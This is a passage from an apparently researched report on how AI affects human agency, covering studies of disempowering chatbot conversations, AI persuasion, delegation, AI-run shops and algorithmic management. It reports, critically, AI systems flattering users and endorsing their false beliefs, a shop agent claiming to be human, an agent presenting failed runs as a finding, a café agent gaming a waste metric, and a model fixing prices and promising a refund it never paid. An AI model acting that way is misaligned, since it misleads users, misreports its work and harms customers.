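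Someone who sends the wrong comment hasn't lost a skill, because they could still have written the right one. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can also lose a skill without being disempowered. People who rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still get where they want to go. Losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the facts, recognize what matters to them or act on their values. Hana's ability to read a council budget is closer to that kind of skill, because without it she can't tell what she is voting for.

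Claude models, rather than people, analysed the 1.5 million conversations. One model discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical help. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A user who regularly asked Claude to decide what was right would count as moderate, and one who trusted only Claude's ethical guidance would count as severe. Claude also summarised the conversations, and the researchers saw only descriptions of groups of similar ones.

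Over 95% of Claude's ratings on a test set were within one level of the human ratings. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation mild would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

Transcripts rarely show what users value or do next, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a visit to a doctor, who controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. This does no harm if the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

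| What the AI might distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 conversations | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,300 would still be about 76,000 a day.

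The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, although a chart in Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software, the most common subject.

### Scripts, verdicts and masters

When users handed over actions to Claude, it most often wrote complete scripts. Some people consulted it 50 to 100 times or more in one conversation about a romance. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending. They sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one. Some later regretted it, and "it wasn't me" was a typical comment.

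On questions of value, users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Although it had heard only one side, Claude called people toxic or narcissistic and sometimes told users to leave them. Users rarely objected. On questions of belief, Claude seldom invented claims itself and more often agreed with what users already suspected, including elaborate stories about relatives or intelligence agencies spying on them.

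A smaller group treated Claude as an authority over them. Most of these users addressed it as a mentor or expert, but some called it "Master" and asked permission for ordinary decisions. A typical question from people who depended on it heavily was whether to shower or eat first. Some of the "Master" conversations may have been role-play, which appears in the summaries. The raters also wrongly included users who had made Claude call *them* master.

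Anthropic emphasises in its summary that users asked for all this, and describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude went along. Kant said much the same about people and their pastors. But Anthropic trains Claude, and Claude could have left more of the judgement with the user by asking what they wanted from the marriage. The company therefore shares responsibility for what happens when people ask to be told what to do.

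Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users asked what they should do in their personal lives in roughly 6% of about 639,000 sampled conversations, each with a different user. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of these requests, and relationships for 12%. Claude flattered users or agreed too readily in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. It did so twice as often when users argued with it. People who want a second opinion may therefore hear their own opinion repeated, although Anthropic says that newer models do this less.

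Experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which Sharma and colleagues cite, found that talking to a flattering AI about a real quarrel made people less willing to repair the relationship. But bad advice from a chatbot doesn't always replace good advice from someone else. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they couldn't find or afford a professional.

### The rise and the approval ratings

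Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The researchers don't know why the rate of troubling conversations rose. Anthropic released two new models in May, but they can't fully explain a rise that took several months. Users were also asking about personal matters more often, but the rate rose within those subjects too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary failures to report, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample even if they had not become more common.

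Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Companies use people's preferences to train their models, so training a model only to win approval might teach it to encourage deference. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the tools Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 invented prompts, the tool neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

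The study covers one company's product, and two of its four authors worked for that company. The other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team had reasons to be biased in either direction. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation. They would have missed anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude, and they couldn't tell whether a user who asked for a script once was soon asking for one every day. The rates roughly indicate how often something looks wrong in a single conversation, but they are little help in estimating how many people are losing control of their lives.

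### Changing people's minds

Many users in Sharma's study wanted Claude to agree with them. Other researchers have tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who disagree with it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Using what the AI knew about a person to tailor its arguments, which many people fear, made less difference than training a model to persuade or telling it how to argue. Training increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so if a chatbot normally moved opinion by 8 points, training would raise that to about 12 at most.

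The methods that made the models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to present more information. A voter who changes her mind because of a true and relevant fact has used her own judgement, so this kind of persuasion can be compatible with freedom of thought. However, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the same methods also made the models less accurate, so the voter may be reasoning well from false claims.

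A later version of *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes experiments in three countries in which people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI. The conversations changed which candidates and policies people supported, and part of the change remained after more than a month. In the American experiment, which Hause Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

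That is a small change for one voter, but it could matter in a close election. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier research compared chatbots with campaign adverts only indirectly, by taking the adverts' effects from older experiments, although press reports often say that chatbots are more persuasive. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics with a machine, whereas most voters would close the window. If both parties used chatbots, their effects might partly cancel out. An assistant that people already consult every day would get their attention more easily, and no rival would counter it.

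Unlike a chatbot that argues openly, a writing assistant can influence people without presenting any argument. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that kept suggesting words in favour of one side. Bengio and colleagues report that the assistant changed both the opinions in the posts and the writers' own. A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on subjects such as the death penalty, even when people were warned about the bias.

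These experiments resemble the forest example, in which a person lets an assistant word a comment and ends up with a different position. An assistant's developers could cause such a shift unintentionally if its suggestions leaned slightly to one side on thousands of subjects. The experiments show that a biased assistant can have this effect, but researchers had biased these assistants deliberately, so the results don't establish whether ordinary ones are doing the same.

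### Writing and ideas that become more alike

Even an assistant that favours no side could narrow the range of opinion if millions of people took their ideas from it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) describes two experiments. In the first, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers judged stories written with ideas from an AI to be more creative and better written than stories people wrote alone, but the AI-assisted stories were more alike. In the second, Indian writers who used an AI's suggestions moved towards a Western style and lost details particular to their culture.

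No single writer in the first experiment has a reason to solve the problem, because each one gains a better story and only someone who reads all the stories notices the loss of variety. A 2025 analysis by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch gives an extreme example. People had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine of those who used ChatGPT independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

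Similar texts don't prove that people have begun to think alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He studied people who wrote argumentative essays with different AI models. The essays became more alike when people used a model trained to follow instructions, but not when they used an earlier model without that training. The similarity came mainly from the sentences the AI wrote, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

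There is good evidence that people produce more similar work when they use AI, but only weak evidence that they think more alike when they aren't using it. The experiments with biased assistants suggest how the first could lead to the second, since people's opinions moved towards the text they had helped to write. Nobody has shown this happening to a whole population, and it would depend on how many different assistants people used and whether those assistants gave similar advice.

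### How much people hand over

Usage data show how far people delegate when they have the choice. Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, and collaborative if the user learns something, asks for comments or works through the task with Claude.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. Delegation did not keep rising steadily after that, and collaborative conversations made up 52% of the total in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

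But these figures leave out much of the work that people now give to AI agents. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) compared its ordinary chat products with Claude Code, which can work by itself for hours. When the output was a blog post or article, a typical chat took 13 rounds of messages, while a typical Claude Code session took a single human instruction. The requests were similar, so the product seems to have changed how much people delegated. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that businesses building Claude into their own software also use it mostly for automated work. As people move from chat to agents, they may delegate more without deciding to.

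People can delegate a task to AI without delegating the decision behind it. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers use its data to study their own questions, and a Stanford team examined about 250,000 conversations from April and May. In more than half of the conversations that involved a task, the task had consequences for other people or would be hard to undo, so people do use Claude for some important matters. But they set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations and usually adapted what Claude gave them.

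They also seemed to take more care when more was at stake. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that high-stakes conversations lasted about twice as long as trivial ones, and that users took only about 13% of the high-stakes output unchanged. However, Claude inferred this from the transcripts, and many people decide what to do with an answer after the conversation ends. A man can also direct every step of a conversation about his will and still rely on Claude for all the reasons behind his decisions.

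Surveys suggest that people prefer to hand over the dull parts of their work. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. They handed over tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users on what they hoped for in ten years. Just over half wanted AI to take over tedious work, and over half wanted to keep meaningful work of their own, with AI as a collaborator.

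The users who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and autonomy. They were as likely as other users to say they learned more with AI. Men in technical jobs were heavily over-represented in the survey, and people can misjudge their own learning, as the English pupils who preferred the chatbot did. The answers suggest that heavy users don't feel like idlers or cattle, but they are weaker evidence that these users are keeping their skills.

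### Whether people want to defer

Economists have measured what people will give up to keep a decision. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz put participants in pairs. One member of each pair could decide about a risky project or let the partner decide, but the partner might put too little effort into making it succeed. The first person named the lowest effort at which they would let the partner decide. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive.

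The researchers then turned the two options into lotteries with the same chances and prizes, but with nothing left to decide, and asked people how much each was worth to them. Someone who cared only about the results would have valued both equally. On average, people valued the lottery that matched giving up the decision about 17% more, so in effect they had demanded extra value of that size before letting someone else decide.

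David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found something similar in the same year. Their participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

This is evidence against the idea that people naturally want to be led, but it also suggests that their preference for deciding has a limit. Someone who demands a 17% better result before giving up a decision will keep it if an AI would do 10% better, and hand it over if the AI would do 30% better. The experiments used small sums and human partners, so these percentages may not apply to decisions about pensions or marriage. Still, if the value people put on deciding stays about the same while AI improves, they will hand over more and more decisions, even though they dislike giving up each one.

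People are more willing to hand over decisions that they might be blamed for. Mary Steffel and colleagues found in 2016 that people were more likely to delegate a choice when it affected someone else, especially if all the options were unpleasant. A manager who has to dismiss one of two employees may be glad to let software choose. This gives people a reason to defer to AI on the decisions for which others most need someone to be accountable.

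People can also want to make a decision themselves even if making it leaves them feeling worse. In 2009 Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar compared American and French parents whose babies had died after life support was withdrawn. In America the parents had usually made the decision, while in France the doctors had. The American parents felt worse, but they did not wish they had given up the choice. An AI that aimed only to keep its users comfortable would take such decisions away from them against their wishes.

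A little control may be enough to satisfy people. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to make forecasts and offered them an algorithm that was imperfect but better than they were. Many refused to use it if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. They were much more willing if they could adjust the forecasts, and it made little difference whether they could change them a lot or only slightly. Allowing small changes is useful for getting people to accept good advice, but it also means that the members of Ruth's planning committee might feel in charge if the system let them decide only a minor detail, such as the colour of the footbridge.

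### When deferring costs freedom

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a fault in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults may choose to let someone else lead. Whether people lose anything by deferring depends on what they still contribute.

Suppose Amira and Ben each ask an AI which of two jobs to take, and both follow its advice. Amira has told it that she wants to live near her father and can accept lower pay. It has given her accurate information before, and she would object if it recommended a job abroad without a good reason. Ben asks it what he ought to want from a job, accepts the answer, and then asks which job fits. Both have left the research and comparison to the AI, but only Amira has her own standard for judging the result.

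Ben may still be free if he agrees with the AI's suggested standard after thinking about it. People often learn what they want by talking to a friend. His freedom depends on whether he could have rejected the suggestion, and whether he would still agree with it if he knew how the AI had arrived at it and who might gain from his choice. If an employer had paid for the recommendation, and Ben would no longer want the job once he knew that, the AI would have manipulated him, even if he had been pleased with the advice.

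Regret is a poor way to tell such cases apart. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs mostly had no regrets, and a person can regret a free choice that turned out badly. Researchers would learn more by asking people what matters to them before they consult an AI, and again some weeks later without an AI's help. If someone's values have changed, researchers could check whether the person can explain why and say what would count against those reasons.

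They could also, with people's consent, have the AI occasionally recommend the option that least fits a person's stated values. Amira would probably notice that the job was a long flight from her father. If Ben accepted whichever job the AI named, he couldn't tell whether its advice had begun to serve someone else.

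## Can present AI systems manage, and where are they already in charge?

As of December 2026, AI systems can do many of a manager's daily tasks, such as drafting plans, ordering stock and answering staff. They are much worse at the whole job, and most of the shops that researchers have let them run have lost money. But software already directs large numbers of warehouse workers and delivery riders, because employers let it assign their work whether or not it would make a good manager. Much of this software is far simpler than the models that lost money running shops.

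### How long a task AI can finish

Forecasters often rely on a measure called the "time horizon", which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed at METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which tends to fail more often as they get longer, and fits a curve to the results. In simple form, the agent's chance of finishing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

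*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

Here *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

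In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year. METR (2026) reported in January that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

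Few employers would accept work that is right half the time. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had a horizon of about four hours at 80% reliability. Its 50% horizon was too long for METR's older tasks to measure reliably. METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee might do the same work in much less time. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and few colleagues to deal with.

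Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than METR's. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks of two or three hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam uses the stricter standard of 80% success and gets 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure for vague or impossible requests. Some of the gap comes from how each organisation estimates human time, but much of it is probably because real work is untidier than METR's tasks.

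OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring the training of new models, succeeding 79% of the time, but they succeeded only 35% of the time when they had to start a training run. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they struggle to plan experiments and that work they present as finished can need a lot of correction. Still, when OpenAI asked the researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

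### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI models could do its own jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short article (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the requirements they would set an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

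Managers have to catch mistakes like one Astra made while running an experiment on other AI models. It gave the models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in anyone who has to judge a colleague.

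These results are slightly less bad for AI than they sound. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and staff had begun to automate it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI masters, its test will keep showing that AI has mastered none of them. An employer might also find a draft that meets 82% of the requirements useful, and pay one person to finish such drafts instead of paying three to do all the work.

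### Why managing is harder than a test

METR's and Epoch's tasks come with a stated goal, whereas managers often have to work out what the goal is. A bakery owner might tell a new manager to "do well this year". The owner may want a higher profit, a second shop or a secure job for the oldest baker, and may not know which until the manager has sacrificed one of them. The manager also has to weigh the baker's wish for Sundays off against customers' demand for bread that day. If the manager raises prices in March and sales have fallen by August, it may be unclear whether the cause was the higher prices or a supermarket that opened in May.

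Companies have improved AI fastest where they can check answers automatically. They can let a model attempt a programming problem many times and reward the attempts that work, but they can't rerun a year at a bakery a thousand times to see which management decisions work. Simulations may help if the simulated customers behave like real ones. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might be weaker elsewhere.

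METR's original tasks lacked most of what makes managing hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of how the tasks differed from real work: a computer could score all of them, none involved other agents, few required care with a limited resource, and very few carried a penalty for mistakes. A shop manager has to deal with competitors, keep to a budget, and avoid mistakes that could lose customers for good.

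The November tests included tasks that need more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

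AI agents also miss things that a good assistant would notice without a reminder. ShellBench tested them on personal tasks in a setting full of emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that in one task, they failed to allow for picking up a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or wrong bill payments 40% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but completed fewer than half of the tasks on all three attempts. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a similar weakness in its successor, which solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wants.

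Managers also have to be dependable over many decisions. If an agent gets each decision right 95% of the time and makes 20 a week, it has about a 36% chance of getting through a week without a mistake. Human managers make mistakes too, so it matters a lot whether the agent catches its errors before they do much damage.

### Shops with an AI manager

In 2025, Anthropic, with help from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a whole business, a very small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month (Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025)). According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the AI was to make a profit from popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices and talk to customers.

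The shopkeeper, which Anthropic called Claudius, was too eager to please. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It lost about $200 of its $1,000 (da Costa, *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*). Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius" (Engadget, *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes*).

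Later that year Anthropic tried again with newer models and better tools. It also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, which was nearly as indulgent as Claudius and approved most of its requests for lenient treatment. Making Claudius follow a procedure, such as checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, helped more than giving it a boss. The shop mostly stopped selling at a loss, but staff could still persuade it to make foolish deals. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal manipulated a similar machine into giving away everything it had, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

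In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop in San Francisco, leased for three years at $7,500 a month. It put $100,000 in an account and told an AI agent called Luna to build a profitable business. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and managed three employees through the messaging service Slack. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it was down $62,000 after about four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports instead that about $60,000 was left after five months, on revenue of about $20,000, which would mean a loss of about $40,000. If the rent came out of the account, the larger loss is more believable, because five months' rent alone is $37,500 and Luna also had to pay for wages and stock.

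Luna was an agreeable but careless boss. It approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. On 27 occasions, employees arrived late and Luna gave no warning. It posted one employee's salary in a public channel, sent messages late at night, and priced a book that normally costs $25 at $48. One employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

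Andon Labs' other agent, Mona, has run a café in Stockholm since April. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for baristas and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed, apparently because it forgot earlier orders. By mid-May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget (Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

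Part of that was the cost of setting up, but the café still wasn't profitable in November. By then Mona was using a newer model from OpenAI. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost as much to run as the café took in.

Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) describes one cause. Over the summer the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so Mona stopped ordering fresh food and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that didn't spoil. Families and office workers came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. The accounts record unsold food as waste but don't record customers who leave hungry. Mona improved the figure it could measure, as Christiano feared institutions would do with machine learning.

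These trials don't show that a person would have done better. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs had no matching shop with a human manager. It also set a harder test than most firms would. A chain with 500 branches could let AI order the stock and keep its human managers, and Luna's failure is very weak evidence of whether that would be profitable.

A more profitable AI might also be a worse boss. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, likes how Luna treats its staff, but says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. In one of the company's simulations in early 2026, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It agreed prices with its competitors and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. Luna's staff were lucky that Andon Labs cared more about studying AI management than about making money.

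Newer models are taking on more ambitious business tasks. Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues (One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). That is more research than many founders do, but designing a business is closer to what AI already does well than keeping customers for a year is.

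### Software that already directs workers

Algorithmic management usually starts with assigning work. In a large Amazon warehouse, software picks the next item and the shelf, and the worker's scanner records when the worker gets there. The software can compare the worker's speed with a target and record any gaps. In 2023 France's data protection authority described three of the measures used in Amazon's French warehouses. One flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last, which might mean carelessness. The other two recorded pauses of one to ten minutes and pauses of ten minutes or more. The authority fined the company, which contested the decision.

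In a 2018 letter about a warehouse in Baltimore, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system for rating workers generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for that reason in roughly a year. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. A supervisor might do that for a worker with a sick child, but would first have to notice the case and be willing to explain the exception.

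Delivery platforms can direct people without giving them orders. Deliveroo's system in Italy scored riders on whether they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked on busy weekend evenings. Riders with the best scores could book the next week's shifts from 11 a.m. on Monday. The rest had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m., when many of the good shifts had gone. Riders who cancelled less than a day ahead could lose points whatever the reason, so those who were ill or on strike risked getting worse shifts the following week. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory.

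The best figures on how widely firms use software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers come from a survey published in 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It asked managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

These figures include any firm that uses even one tool, which may be a simple program that draws up the rota and leaves the manager free to change it. They show that the practice is common, but not that software runs nine out of ten American workplaces.

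Most of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions. But 28% were concerned that it was unclear who was accountable for a bad decision, 27% that they couldn't easily follow the software's reasoning, and about as many that the tools did not protect workers' health. The survey did not include workers, who might have had other concerns.

Researchers who have asked workers about management software find that its effect on their discretion depends on what it controls. In 2019 Alex Wood and colleagues studied freelancers in Africa and South-East Asia who found work such as translation and data entry through online platforms. The platforms rated the results but left people mostly free to decide how and when to work, and many valued that freedom. The freelancers also had to work long, irregular hours to keep their ratings up. Warehouse workers have less freedom because the software times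 how long they take to handle each item.

Lindsey Cameron, who studied ride-hailing for years and drove for an app herself, reported in 2024 that drivers constantly make choices within narrow limits. They can accept or refuse a ride, wait in another street or stop for the day, but the app sets the fare and selects which rides to offer. These small choices helped drivers feel in control, and many came to see the work as a good job. The forecasters in Dietvorst's experiments were similarly content to adjust an algorithm slightly.

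Some workers prefer a machine's orders to a person's. Bing Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that warehouse workers in China thought an algorithm assigned work more fairly than a human did. They also picked goods more than 15% faster when they believed an algorithm had assigned the work. Human supervisors can have favourites, and workers may be glad to avoid that.

Workers also overrule software, but their employers can learn from these decisions. In another Chinese warehouse, Jiankun Sun and colleagues studied packers who took a bigger box than an algorithm had recommended. Among parcels the researchers picked out as likely to cause trouble, packers did this 29.5% of the time. When the researchers changed the algorithm to allow for the packers' habits, the share fell to 23.8% and packing got faster. The packers had been right often enough to improve the algorithm, and afterwards they had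 less reason to use their own judgement.

Paul's timed visits in the care home are an extreme case of what many of these workers already experience. Unlike Paul, though, most of them can go home to a flat their employer doesn't control, and many can look for another job.

### Software in government

Governments gave software power over citizens before capable AI existed. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The agency took each person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone had earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest, the software counted A$1,000 for every fortnight. It then flagged the person as having hidden income while out of work and owing benefits back.

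Officials had used such averages before, but they had usually checked them. Under the new scheme, people who received a debt notice had to prove it wrong, often with payslips that were years old. The government eventually agreed to refund or cancel hundreds of thousands of debts. An official inquiry in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and criticised the ministers and officials behind it. The software did only simple arithmetic, but the scheme did so much harm because the government had removed the officials' checks and put the burden of proof on people with little money.

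More capable AI can also give one group of officials power over the work of another. In 2025 an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, used an AI model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". ProPublica, a news organisation, found that the program read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and valued some at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. The department said its staff reviewed the recommendations before cancelling anything. People therefore made the final decisions, but staff had to defend the contracts the program had flagged.

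Albania's AI "minister" is the best-known case of a government that says it is handing decisions to AI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's website, responsibility for public procurement. Rama promised this would make tenders "100% free of corruption" and said the decisions would pass to Diella step by step. The government didn't explain how people would supervise Diella or prevent its manipulation.

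Diella got a lot of publicity in its first months, but there was less evidence that it was deciding tenders. It addressed parliament in a video, dressed in traditional costume, and Rama later announced that it was "pregnant" with 83 AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his party. Opposition politicians argued that the constitution doesn't allow a program to be a minister. Legally, Diella was barely a minister, because the decree that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it.

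In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had senior officials of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging the agency's own tenders. Whatever the courts decide, the case shows the weakness in Rama's promise. Even if a program has no family ties to bidders, the people who write its instructions, choose its data and buy its computers may have them.

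The United Arab Emirates has larger plans. In 2025 its government announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies, in January 2026. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, aims to automate all its government processes by 2027. Ministers still formally make the decisions, but if they come to approve whatever the system advises, their role will resemble that of the British king in Kulveit's example. Residents of the Emirates already had no way to vote their rulers out, so the more immediate question for them is whether they will still be able to find an official who can make an exception.

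### Who holds the decisions

The cases differ a great deal in how much the software does, but people set the goals in all of them.

| Case | Who sets the goal | Who can overrule the system | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna's shop | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, at any time | Andon Labs, which loses the money |
| Amazon's warehouse targets | The company | Supervisors, within company rules | The company, if a worker or regulator challenges it |
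| Deliveroo's scores in Italy | The company | The company, and later a court | The company, which had to pay damages |
| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials | Officials, and later the courts | The state, but only after claimants had paid for years |
| Diella | Albania's prime minister | The prime minister | The prime minister, under the decree |
| The Emirates' cabinet adviser | The government | Ministers | The government, which voters cannot dismiss |

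Software now makes many small, frequent decisions with almost no human involvement, such as which shelf a warehouse worker visits next, which delivery rider gets an order, and what a ride costs at a given moment. Firms rarely review these decisions individually because a check would usually cost more than it saved. One wrong decision does little harm by itself, but many together can determine how someone spends a working day.

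More important decisions, such as how fast a worker must be and who loses a job or a benefit, have mostly passed from one group of people to another. A foreman could once overlook a slow week because a worker's father had died. When a few people at headquarters set one target for every warehouse, they gain that discretion, and the foreman and the worker both lose power to people who have probably never met them. These workers come closest to this report's definition of cattle when they have no independent appeal, but a company or a ministry that uses software holds the power over them, as the republican critics would expect.

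People still make almost all decisions about what an organisation is for. Shareholders choose directors, parliaments pass budgets, and judges give verdicts, though any of them may rely on AI for drafts and forecasts. Even Luna's shop, the most complete handover of management to AI, depends on a goal, a lease and a bank account that people provided.

Middle managers are more exposed than either group, because much of their work consists of rotas, orders, reports and messages. Luna and Mona could already produce all of these, though not reliably. They were worst at noticing an unhappy customer, refusing an unreasonable request and remembering what they had bought the month before. Better models will probably fix the memory problem first. It will be harder for companies to train an AI to notice customers who leave without buying, because its records contain only those who buy something.

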